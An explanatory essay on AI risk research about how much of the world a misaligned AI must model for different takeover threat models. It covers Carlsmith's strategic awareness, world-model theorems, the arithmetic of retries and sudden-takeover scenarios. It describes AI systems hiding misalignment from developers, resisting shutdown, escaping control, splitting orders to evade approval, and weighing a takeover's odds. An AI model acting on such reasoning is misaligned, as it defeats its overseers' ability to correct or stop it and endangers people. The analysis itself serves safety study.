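# Which threat models of misaligned AI require global rather than local strategic awareness

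## What is strategic awareness, and when is it local or global?

An AI system has strategic awareness when it plans using a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power. Power here means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing hardware, infrastructure, or influence over people. The concept comes from the study of risks from advanced AI. Some researchers worry that future AI systems with faulty objectives could take control away from humanity, and the usual account of how this would happen assumes that the system understands what control would let it do.

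Some threat models require a misaligned AI to understand much more than others do. A system that seizes the world within weeks would seemingly have to foresee how armies and governments will react, while a trading program that slowly comes to own much of a market may need to understand little beyond that market. This difference affects how soon each threat could arise and what developers should test for.

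### Carlsmith's definition

The definition of strategic awareness comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an Open Philanthropy report that examines a six-premise argument for human disempowerment by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They use a model of the world to plan which actions would serve their objectives, and then carry out those actions. They also have strategic awareness, meaning the models they plan with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent the consequences of gaining and maintaining different forms of power over people and the real-world environment.

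Carlsmith offers two questions as a loose test of strategic awareness: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system has models that would let it answer about as well as a human can, and it uses those same models to generate its plans. Carlsmith leaves open how the system stores or computes any of this, as long as it behaves as one would predict if it really did plan this way.

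AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails the test. It plans by comparing where possible moves lead, but its model covers only the Go board. Self-driving cars fail too, in Carlsmith's judgement, though he adds that he had not investigated them. As he understood the cars of 2021, they combined map-like route planning with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. That is enough to change lanes but far too little to answer either question. The cars do predict what people will do, so modelling people is evidently not enough. The model also has to cover what power over them, or over the surroundings, would change.

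A combination of programs can be strategically aware even if none of them is by itself. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with one component that proposes plans, a second that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that breaks them into tasks.

### Local and global awareness

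Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and his two questions require different amounts of it. A system might answer the question about computing power using only a model of its task, since with twice the hardware it could search twice as many options. To answer the question about the off switch, it would also need to model people, or at least the few who can reach the switch. A system could answer both well and still lack a usable understanding of the wider world, such as what a navy is for.

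This section divides the continuum by how much of the world a system's models cover, a working convention that does not appear in Carlsmith's report. Strategic awareness is local when the models cover only one setting, such as a task, a firm, a market or the people who oversee the system. It is global when they cover how states, armed forces, economies and infrastructure interact, and how people would respond to a bid for control. The border is not sharp, since a decent model of the oil market includes a lot of politics. Breadth also does not guarantee accuracy, so a system with a sketchy model of everything may be worse placed to gain power than one that understands a single ministry very well.

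Local awareness is also different from specialised skill, because a system's skills can be narrow without its awareness being local. Carlsmith discusses a system that excels at one kind of scientific research and is poor at hacking or military strategy, but he stipulates that it has strategic awareness.

Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a pump manufacturer, its objective is a low recorded cost per part, and it has no model of power. It predicts prices, delivery times and suppliers' replies to its offers, and it finds that large orders with a single supplier bring discounts. Managers like the savings and raise its budget. The agent now controls more money than before, although its planning never represented a larger budget as worth having.

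Once the agent has a model of its firm, it can predict that orders above a certain sum go to a finance manager for approval, that she looks mainly at the quarterly figures, and that a higher approval limit would open up cheaper contracts. It can then plan to split an order so that each piece stays under the limit, or to book savings just before the budget review. These plans are small bids for power, based on a fairly accurate picture of what success would bring. The agent's strategic awareness is local, because it could not foresee what a competition authority would do if the firm cornered the supply of some component.

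An agent with global strategic awareness has a model of the wider world, so it could foresee that too. It could understand that waterworks in several countries depend on one type of valve, that whoever holds the stock has leverage over those countries' governments, and that the governments might seize the stock or shut the agent down in response. On an ordinary day, though, the agent might place the same order whichever of the three descriptions was true, and an observer who saw only the order could not tell them apart.

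### Knowing, using and wanting

A system that understands power will seek it only if several other conditions also hold.

Knowledge is the easiest part of strategic awareness for a system to acquire. Carlsmith remarks that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. But a language model that can write a good essay on coups does not necessarily choose its words for their effects. Carlsmith's later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, requires "planning-driven behavior", meaning that the output comes from a process that predicts the consequences of possible outputs and selects among them. His definition of strategic awareness already includes using knowledge in planning, so a system that only has the knowledge does not qualify.

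Even a capable planner may never consider a plan for gaining power. Someone fetching a friend a coffee does not consider world conquest as a way to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, though he would profit from it. The coffee-fetcher loses nothing by not considering conquest, but the sociopath has made a mistake by his own standards. A more thorough search would correct that mistake, so his failure to think of the robbery is a poor safeguard.

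Saying that an AI system "wants" power is shorthand for how its criteria rank its options, and a system could have excellent global awareness and still rank a bid for power last. Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) sets out what must be true for a system to seek power. The system must give weight to the consequences of its actions over a long enough period. If it has only ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to hack into extra computers and use them. It must also rank its best option for seizing power above its best alternative, given what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and what it would have to do along the way. An employee who knows how to break into the payment system faces a similar choice, and most employees don't take the money.

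Carlsmith's 2021 report defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. This differs from incompetence, such as a trading program misjudging a stock. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. For example, a controller that sends electricity to one town and neglects another during storms may do serious harm, but people can notice and correct it. Misaligned power-seeking would begin if the controller hacked into more computers to improve its routing, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid.

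The instrumental convergence hypothesis connects the two. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans strategically towards a faulty objective will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, and strategic awareness lets it recognise them. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim. Training might, for instance, produce systems that habitually pass over plans to gain or keep power, though he suspects this would be delicate to achieve. By 2025 he thought he had left the idea too vague, because having some incentive to seek power does not determine what a system will do overall.

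One of Carlsmith's examples also suggests that agents can learn to control resources with very little understanding. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. The agents learned to seize and lock the boxes and ramps in their environment. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning to attribute to them. Anything they learned about the value of resources was about one small simulated world.

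### Strategic and situational awareness

Strategic awareness is most often confused with situational awareness. In aviation, medicine and the military, situational awareness has an older and broader meaning: an internal picture of one's surroundings that supports good decisions. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes how researchers measured it in simulated air battles by pausing the exercise and asking operators about their heading, altitude and enemies. In AI research, the term usually concerns the system itself. Berglund and colleagues, in *Taken out of context* (2023), call a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), add knowledge of how people can modify the system, and report that leading models are starting to show such awareness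 reliably in experiments.

Situational and strategic awareness can each exist without much of the other. A model might recognise a test from the style of the prompt without knowing what it could gain by passing. A military planning program might forecast how closing a strait would affect world trade without having any representation of itself. In practice the two overlap, partly because definitions of situational awareness tend to be broad. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes knowledge of how humans will respond to a system's behaviour in a range of situations, which is also a large part of what a bid for power would require.

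Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes more clearly between general information about the world and "self-locating" information about a system's own place in it, including what sort of model it is, which lab is training it, and what reward it is trained on. A system needs both kinds to answer his question about the off switch, because it has to know that people switch off computers and that it runs on one.

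Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a concept that Carlsmith cites as closely related to his own. An agent with this awareness understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that it exists within a complicated real world relevant to its goals. Most of this knowledge is local. According to the entry, an agent has a default incentive to avoid shutdown once it understands that a computer that is off will execute no more of its actions, which requires no knowledge of states or armies. If this is right, a system could resist its overseers well before it could plan a takeover.

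*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses "strategic awareness" differently, for the fourth of five levels of situational awareness, at which a system reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment. A system could reach that level without modelling anything beyond its developer, so evidence of strategic awareness in this sense is not evidence of the global kind.

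### The threat models, and what they could "require"

A threat model is a causal account of how a certain kind of AI system could lead to a certain harm. In a sudden decisive takeover, an AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it before people can respond. Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In gradual influence-seeking, systems whose behaviour expands their influence become entrenched in institutions and economies until people can no longer remove them. In resource accumulation through ordinary commerce, systems earn, buy and invest until they control so much that people cannot easily take it back.

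Gradual disempowerment is a limiting case, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone making a coordinated bid for power. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI.

Whether any of these threat models requires global strategic awareness depends on what "requires" means. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls situational awareness "plausibly a precondition for successful misaligned power-seeking", because a model may need a sophisticated understanding of its situation to make plans that disempower humans. This is a strong claim, even with "plausibly", but it applies only to successful attempts. A system with a poor grasp of the world might still try to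 gain power, fail, and do damage in the process.

Strategic awareness is necessary for a threat model if removing it, while leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged, would make the harm impossible. It is only helpful if removing it would make the harm slower or less likely. Judging what is impossible calls for some humility. Carlsmith thinks that arguments that AI systems will need a capability for a task because humans use it have a poor track record. He notes that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, yet it was unclear in 2021 whether the language models that wrote code did any.

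Timing also matters, since a scenario may need global awareness from the start or only at the end. Arbital lists three ways an agent could acquire the big picture: its programmers could teach it, it could be general enough to learn unaided, or it could start with a talent for self-improvement and become general enough along the way. The purchasing agent might follow a version of the third route. It could win a larger budget using only its model of the firm, spend the money on computing power, and only then begin to model the outside world. A scenario that needs global awareness from the start cannot begin until systems have it, whereas one that needs it only in the final stage could already be under way with much weaker systems, though people would then have longer to notice.

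## What determines how much of the world an AI must model for a plan to work?

An AI system with a narrow model of its surroundings can still gain power if its plans keep working. How much it must understand depends on the range of goals it must handle and the number of chances it gets. A theorem from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from the results of their actions, addresses the range of goals, and the effect of the number of chances follows from simple arithmetic.

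### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. For such agents, this contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because a machine that keeps sensing and reacting can use the world as its own model.

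The environment in the proof consists of states, actions, and a fixed probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A world model estimates those probabilities to within a limited error. A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an agent can have several to choose from. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, written n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

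The regret condition limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available result. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often a lever opens a door. They let the agent choose between two goals: the lever works at most 30 times in the next 100 pulls, or it works more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent will usually pick the likelier. They then repeat the offer with every threshold from 0 to 100. The agent switches sides near the number of successes it should expect, and the switching point gives away the probability. If the true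 probability is p, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a lever works half the time. An agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 101 can be wrong about that probability by at most about 0.075. At depth 1,001, the maximum error falls to about 0.024. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have the probability right to within about 0.07 at that depth, so long goals require accuracy even from unreliable agents. Rare outcomes allow much larger errors relative to their probability. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of some result, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be nearly five times that chance, and it may never have learned that the result is possible. A government seizing goods in response to a routine purchase might be such a result.

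Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold even when an agent fails at some goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not need a world model. When every goal concerns the next state, an agent only has to know which action is best, so even an optimal agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, a sales program that has learned that discounts work better than adverts does not need to know how often either one works. The program may still contain a model, but its success is not evidence that it does.

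The original proof assumed an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions for agents with δ below one half. The guarantee is looser because an agent that randomises can hedge between the two bets. With δ = 0.1 and the lever that works half the time, goals of depth 201 determine the probability to within about 0.08.

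The proof that extends the result to partial observability uses goals that an agent can achieve by wandering at random, so the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it decides which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true state of the world. This second exception could cover much commercial software. The purchasing agent in the earlier example aimed for a low *recorded* cost per part, and an agent can be excellent at that without knowing what happens outside the ledger.

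### How far the model must reach

The environment in the theorem is whatever the agent's goals concern. If a system is competent only at goals inside one firm, the theorem implies only that it has a model of that firm, which is local awareness at most. So none of this shows that a capable AI must understand the whole world.

Later work makes the required model even smaller. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent which reacts only to its current state cannot maintain any fixed standard of success once goals become deep enough. They conclude that competence is always patchy, and that behaviour guarantees an accurate model only for the transitions an agent exploits reliably. In one test, they put a key and a door in parts of a maze where their method had certified the agent's model, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly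 optimal route. When they put a pen and paper in uncertified parts, it often got stuck in loops. Their method has to check the agent's model against the true probabilities or good estimates of them, which are available for a maze but hardly for a government's response to an attempted takeover.

An agent can also ignore many differences between the places where it works. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. It proves that an agent's memory must distinguish two environments when both lead it to the same decision point but call for different actions there. If the same actions are best in both, the agent can treat them as one place. A purchasing agent could therefore work in two countries with very different constitutions without representing the difference, as long as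 the same orders were best in both.

The theorem concerns competence across many goals, whereas a takeover is a single plan, so the theorem does not prove that a takeover requires global strategic awareness. A system could in principle follow a plan that somebody else had worked out, or stumble on one. But the theorem makes it implausible that a system could reliably find workable long plans in unfamiliar parts of the world without having modelled those parts.

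The theorem also gives a reason for concern because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective, including those that played no part in training. An AI trained on a wide range of legitimate work in logistics, finance and diplomacy might acquire most of the knowledge it would need for a bid for power, without anyone intending it.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. The proof therefore does not establish that the agent has strategic awareness, let alone a preference for power. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the world models of agents built on language models are also often partial and spread across prompts, model weights,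 tools and controller code, where people struggle to inspect or update them.

Real environments may also break the remaining assumptions. The proof requires a finite environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. People change their behaviour when they notice what an AI is doing, and an AI that its operators have deleted cannot return to its earlier state. Richens and colleagues expect that realistic environments would constrain agents even more, but they have not proved this. They do show that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This matters for any attempt to seize control, because the attempt would change how everyone else behaves. The AI's model of the world could then be badly wrong, even if it had worked well before.

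### Trial and error, and selection

If an agent can keep trying, it often needs very little knowledge. Cifuentes describes an environment with three states, two of which look identical to the agent. If the agent always takes the same action in those two, it never reaches the third. If it acts at random, it is certain to get there eventually, even though it can't tell the first two apart.

Blind search can take a very large number of attempts. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one sequence of actions works. With ten options at each of ten steps, blind search takes ten billion attempts on average. A partial model that narrows each step to two sensible options cuts this to 1,024. But if the model wrongly rules out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. In a small test with a simulated robot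 arm and three blocks, a language model that considered every action found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When the options were narrowed to actions that seemed possible, the search succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average.

Feedback helps even more than a partial model. If the agent learns after each action whether it was the right one, and can continue from there, it can try up to ten options for each step and move on when one works. It then needs at most 100 attempts to get through the same ten steps. Blind search takes so many attempts because the agent learns nothing until the end.

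Such feedback is often unavailable. Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that learning from scratch by trial and error can require too many resources to be practical, and that real environments may not offer easy attempts that can be reset. This is one reason developers want agents to start with general knowledge.

Selection among many systems can produce a similar result even if no single system learns anything. Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents with slightly different habits, and some agents happen to split large orders. Their orders avoid the finance manager's review, their figures look better, and other firms copy them. After several rounds most of the agents split their orders, although none of them models the manager or the effects of a higher spending limit. The process needs variation between systems, results that depend on their habits,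 and some way for successful habits to spread. Many firms must also absorb the losses from habits that fail.

Selection can also reward luck. If 1,000 trading programs each guess at random on ten even bets, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will win all ten, but copying that program would give no advantage. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a system understands its market, and when enough systems compete, it may not even show that the system's method works.

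Neither trial and error nor selection guarantees that a system will lack a world model. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned through trial and error, but the theorem implies that a system trained the same way on a wide range of goals that take many steps would contain such a model. The two processes replace awareness most completely when the task is narrow and recurs often.

### One attempt against many

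A plan with ten steps that must all succeed works about 35% of the time if the steps are independent and each is 90% reliable. Raising the plan's success rate to 90% requires each step to be about 99% reliable. To have a 90% chance of success in one attempt, an AI would probably have to know much more about how people will respond at each step, unless an overwhelming technical advantage made their responses matter less.

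Now suppose the AI can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole plan works about 90% of the time. Allowing one retry per step helps as much as cutting the error rate at every step by a factor of ten, and the AI doesn't need to understand the world any better. It only has to notice the failure and still be able to try again.

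Trading tolerates even more error. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 independent trades, each with a 55% chance of winning one unit and a 45% chance of losing one. It loses about 450 of them, but its average total gain is 100 units, with a standard deviation of about 31, and its chance of losing money overall is below one in a thousand. It does not need to know why it tends to be right, and market prices supply some of the information it would otherwise have to work out. By contrast, a ten-step plan in which every step must succeed, each with the same 55% chance, would work about once in 400 attempts.

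The trader does need enough money to survive its losses. If it starts with only ten units, it has about a 13% chance of going broke, even though it profits on average. With 50 units, the risk is almost zero. More resources therefore let an agent survive more mistakes, which partly makes up for knowing less.

This arithmetic fits a remark by Richens and colleagues about animals. An animal that had to solve the tasks in their proof without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death, would have to meet the regret condition and would therefore need a world model. More generally, a system that gets only one attempt is under pressure to understand its surroundings in advance.

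The distinction between one attempt and many is not sharp in practice, because an AI could rehearse parts of a plan. It might break into thousands of practice computers before it attacked a real one, so that several of its ten steps were close to 99% reliable from the start. It could not similarly rehearse how the world's governments would respond to an AI seizing control, so for that part it would have to rely on history, simulation and whatever general understanding it had.

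### When repetition stops helping

Retries help a plan much less when one of its steps is irreversible. If each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, and nine of ten steps allow one retry but the tenth does not, the plan works about 82% of the time, and most of the remaining risk comes from the tenth step. An AI would then gain most from a better model of whatever determines whether that step succeeds. A model of the bank may be enough if the step is a payment, but for an open challenge to a state, the AI needs to know how the state and its allies would react. A plan's need for global awareness thus depends less on its length than on which parts of the world determine whether its irreversible steps succeed.

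Opponents who adapt have a similar effect. Suppose a failed step alerts the people trying to stop the AI, so that the retry works only half the time. The ten-step plan then succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 90%. The trader has the same problem if its competitors discover its method. If its win rate falls to 50% after the first 100 trades, it gains an average of ten units in total over all 1,000 trades. To foresee such reactions, a system needs a model of the people who might respond, and they may be outside the setting it knows. The purchasing agent could learn a lot about its suppliers by trial and error and still have no warning of a competition authority that acts only once.

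Correlated errors are easier to overlook. The trader's standard deviation is 31 only if its trades are independent. If every pair of trades has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 104, which is more than the average gain. Retries have the same problem, since an AI that fails because it misunderstands how a bank checks identities will probably fail again if it still misunderstands them. Running many copies of one model would not necessarily help either, since the copies would share its blind spots, leaving little variation to select from.

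However, correlation can help a plan in which every step must succeed. If all ten steps depend on the same fact, such as whether one piece of widely used software has a flaw, they may succeed or fail together, and the plan's chance of success rises from 35% towards 90%. Such a takeover plan would require less knowledge of the world than its ten steps suggest, although the AI would have no second chance if it was wrong about the software.

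## How much must an AI understand to take over suddenly?

An AI that tried to take over suddenly would have little room for trial and error. It would be acting against the whole world at once, and if people defeated the attempt, they would probably not allow another. Even a ten-step plan whose steps are each 90% reliable works only about a third of the time, so the AI would seem to need a very good model of states, armies and rival AIs. In the best-known scenarios, though, a lot happens before anyone notices, and much of it happens inside one company.

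### Three versions of the scenario

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes how an AI that starts as mere software could come to rule the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, lists four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its abilities rise explosively. Next it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first so nobody can oppose it.

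By the last phase the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, which it can use to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, an internally coordinated power with no opponents. He lists six "superpowers" that would help: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. Grace explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom expects a full superintelligence to have all six. His scenario therefore assumes global strategic awareness from the moment the AI matures, and leaves open whether a system with fewer superpowers could take over with less awareness.

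In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a more detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own AI research. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people at most mental work, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the "race" ending, the AI waits until enough robots exist, kills everyone with a bioweapon, and continues industrialising.

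Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fictional AI takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as one possible path among many. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, the AI explores many ways to gain power and then releases a seemingly mild virus that causes cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The AI gains power because people come to depend on it, so it has to understand what people will do when they are frightened and ill.

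### What the AI must predict at each stage

While it is still weak, a misaligned AI has to keep its developer from noticing that it is misaligned. It must predict what the developer tests for, who reads its outputs, and what would lead those people to retrain it or switch it off. All of this concerns one company, so local awareness provides much of what the AI needs. Carlsmith describes an AI that could manipulate its own training to protect its values from change but could not escape or take over the world.

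Concealment can still fail because of events outside the company. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the United States centralises computing power and brings in external oversight. Outside researchers join the work on alignment, and the developers switch to a design that preserves the AI's written reasoning, which lets them catch misalignment as it emerges. An AI that understood OpenBrain's staff very well might have hidden its misalignment from them and still failed to predict that outsiders would join.

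The AI must also decide how long to hide. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that discussions of sudden takeover overlook the advantages of patience for a system that does not die. But waiting only makes sense if the AI's position will last. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, imagines two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, an AI that waited a year could face several stronger systems, or its developer could have replaced it. To time a takeover well, the AI must understand the whole industry and the governments that might intervene.

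An AI at first needs mostly technical knowledge to gain capability. Bostrom thinks an early seed AI might be good at programming and engineering but poor at politics. This weakness need not last long, because a system that is good enough at improving intelligence can build the skills it lacks, including political ones. A takeover could therefore begin with a system that models only its own code, hardware and experiments.

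In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is also eager to give its AI computing power, so the AI doesn't need to scheme for it. The company wants its models to speed up research, and by January 2027 each of its researchers manages a team of AIs and its algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI help. The AI would have a harder time if it escaped. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the current model might be able to break into servers, copy itself and evade detection, but has doubts about how well it would do over the following weeks.

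A takeover would also require physical resources such as chips, electricity and robots. These depend on supply chains that cross many borders, and a government can cut them off. The AI could leave people to manage the supply chains for as long as they wanted to build the same things it did. Once it wanted more than they would willingly supply, it would have to predict when they would refuse and what they would do if they discovered why it was asking.

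Local awareness is least adequate when the AI openly tries to take control. The AI must predict whether governments will recognise what is happening and act together, and how quickly their armed forces can act. Other advanced AIs might help it, fight it or try to take control themselves. It must also know which power stations, networks and factories it depends on, because it would soon lose control if the fighting cut off its electricity.

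Some of these predictions could be easy. An AI would need little insight into society to expect that sick people will seek help from whoever can cure them, as in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares. But the AI in that story would also have to judge whether a rival system might find the cures first, whether governments would give it the resources and authority it wanted, and whether anyone would trace the disease back to it in time. It could not answer those questions if it understood only one hospital or one company.

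What the AI needs to hold control depends partly on whether people are still there. Bostrom discusses the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage. In 1946 it offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency if the great powers gave up their vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. An AI that wanted to rule through institutions would have to anticipate calculations like Stalin's for as long as it ruled.

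An AI might also have to predict what its own copies would do. Bostrom imagines a hundred conspirators, of whom sixty could seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of those sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives everyone a reason not to start. He thinks a single unified AI would avoid this problem. Carlsmith is less sure that copies of one model would be unified, since each copy might want power for itself.

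### Deciding whether to try

An AI could have all this information and still have to work out whether a takeover was worth attempting. Carlsmith illustrates his framework for this decision with the employee who can break into her company's payment system. She could steal $10 million and puts her chances of success at 50-50. If she succeeds, she will have to abandon her normal life and live abroad under another name. The attempt requires her to lie and steal, which she may dislike, and if she fails, the police may catch her. Her alternative is to keep a job she may quite enjoy.

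If the AI simply maximises expected value, which Carlsmith does not assume, the considerations in such a choice combine into a threshold. Let S be the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the path, F the value of failure, A the value of the best alternative, and p the chance of success. A bid is worth making when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than A. As long as success is better than failure, this means

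p > (A − F) / (S − F).

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and not trying 60, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would delete the AI and undo everything it had achieved, the chance must be above 80%.

To estimate these values, the AI needs to know about much more than its own laboratory. Carlsmith points out that taking over a damaged world may be less attractive. If a war would reduce the value of success from 100 to 50, an AI with an alternative worth 60 should not attempt a takeover even if it were certain to win. The AI would also expect to gain less if it had to share power with other AIs that had helped it. The size of these losses depends on who would resist the takeover and what it would take to overcome them.

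Even an AI's best alternative to takeover can depend on politics. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses an amnesty in which a company or government rewards misaligned AIs for turning themselves in. An AI that wanted to make paperclips might receive a million of them. An AI that could easily take over would have no reason to accept, but a weaker one might prefer the offer to its other options. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried that humans would break such a deal, because AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might not want to let a misaligned system keep running. Before accepting, the AI would have to judge how far it could trust courts, voters and future governments.

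A very ambitious AI might attempt a takeover without estimating its chances carefully. Bostrom observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, because most resources are worth less to it the more it has. An AI might not value resources this way. If it values success at 1,000, failure at 0 and not trying at 60, any chance of success above 6% justifies an attempt, so it only has to know that its chance is not negligible. Such an AI might act on a rather poor model of the world, and it would usually fail.

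Ignorance can also prevent a takeover attempt, since an AI can only choose among the options it recognises. An AI that overestimates the army's strength may miss an opportunity that a better-informed one would take. Poor strategic awareness therefore makes an AI's behaviour harder to predict without reliably making it safer.

### Can a technical lead replace understanding?

A strong enough AI might not need to consider how people would respond. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. Its leaders would not have to know which generals were loyal or how foreign parliaments would vote, because nothing those people decided could change the outcome. An AI with a comparable lead could apparently ignore most of politics.

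In Carlsmith's framework, such a lead would also simplify the AI's decision. If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the AI hardly has to consider what failure would be like. If it can also choose among many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do, such as lying. It then needs only a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative. It can also estimate its chances less precisely. An AI that needs a 60% chance of success and has a 99% chance can underestimate by 30 percentage points and still make the right choice by its own lights.

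But the AI still has to know that it has such a lead, which depends on what everyone else can do. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So besides its own abilities, the AI needs to know what governments and rival laboratories have, including what they keep secret.

An AI much more intelligent than people might still be unable to take over. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could be very powerful because humans gained so much power from a modest increase in intelligence over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such gain. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant is safe from mice but cannot govern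 them.

Suppose an AI has broken into every computer it has tried, but only one in ten systems with that record could defeat the whole world. If it knows nothing else, it should put its chance of success at about 10%, even if it is the one that could succeed. If it requires at least a 60% chance before attempting a takeover, it should not attempt one. To become more confident, it would have to learn about the defences it has not yet met, and probing them might alert people.

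Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligence would necessarily have so large a lead. Slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world, and the superintelligence's developer might have used them to strengthen security and monitor its behaviour. Competing companies' AIs would also be improving rapidly. He still finds a decisive advantage "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities rise extremely fast. The size of the lead depends largely on what other people and AIs have been doing, so the AI cannot measure it with a purely local model.

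Some technical leads also consist of social understanding. Bostrom's other example of overwhelming superiority is a propaganda campaign so effective that other nations lay down their arms voluntarily. A system could hardly design that campaign without an exceptional model of the people it targets. European settlers in the Americas had better technology than the people they displaced, but its value depended partly on local politics. Astral Codex Ten recounts that settlers often gained a foothold because a leader who was losing a civil war offered them one in exchange for military aid.

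A specialised engineering system is perhaps the best candidate for a takeover without social understanding. Bostrom considers an AI that can invent advanced computers or weapons from a user's general description but has no other remarkable skills. He suspects that it might need a wide range of abilities to interpret requests, predict how a design will behave in practice, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. The system could stay narrow if human users did those things, but the users would then supply the strategic awareness and would probably take power themselves.

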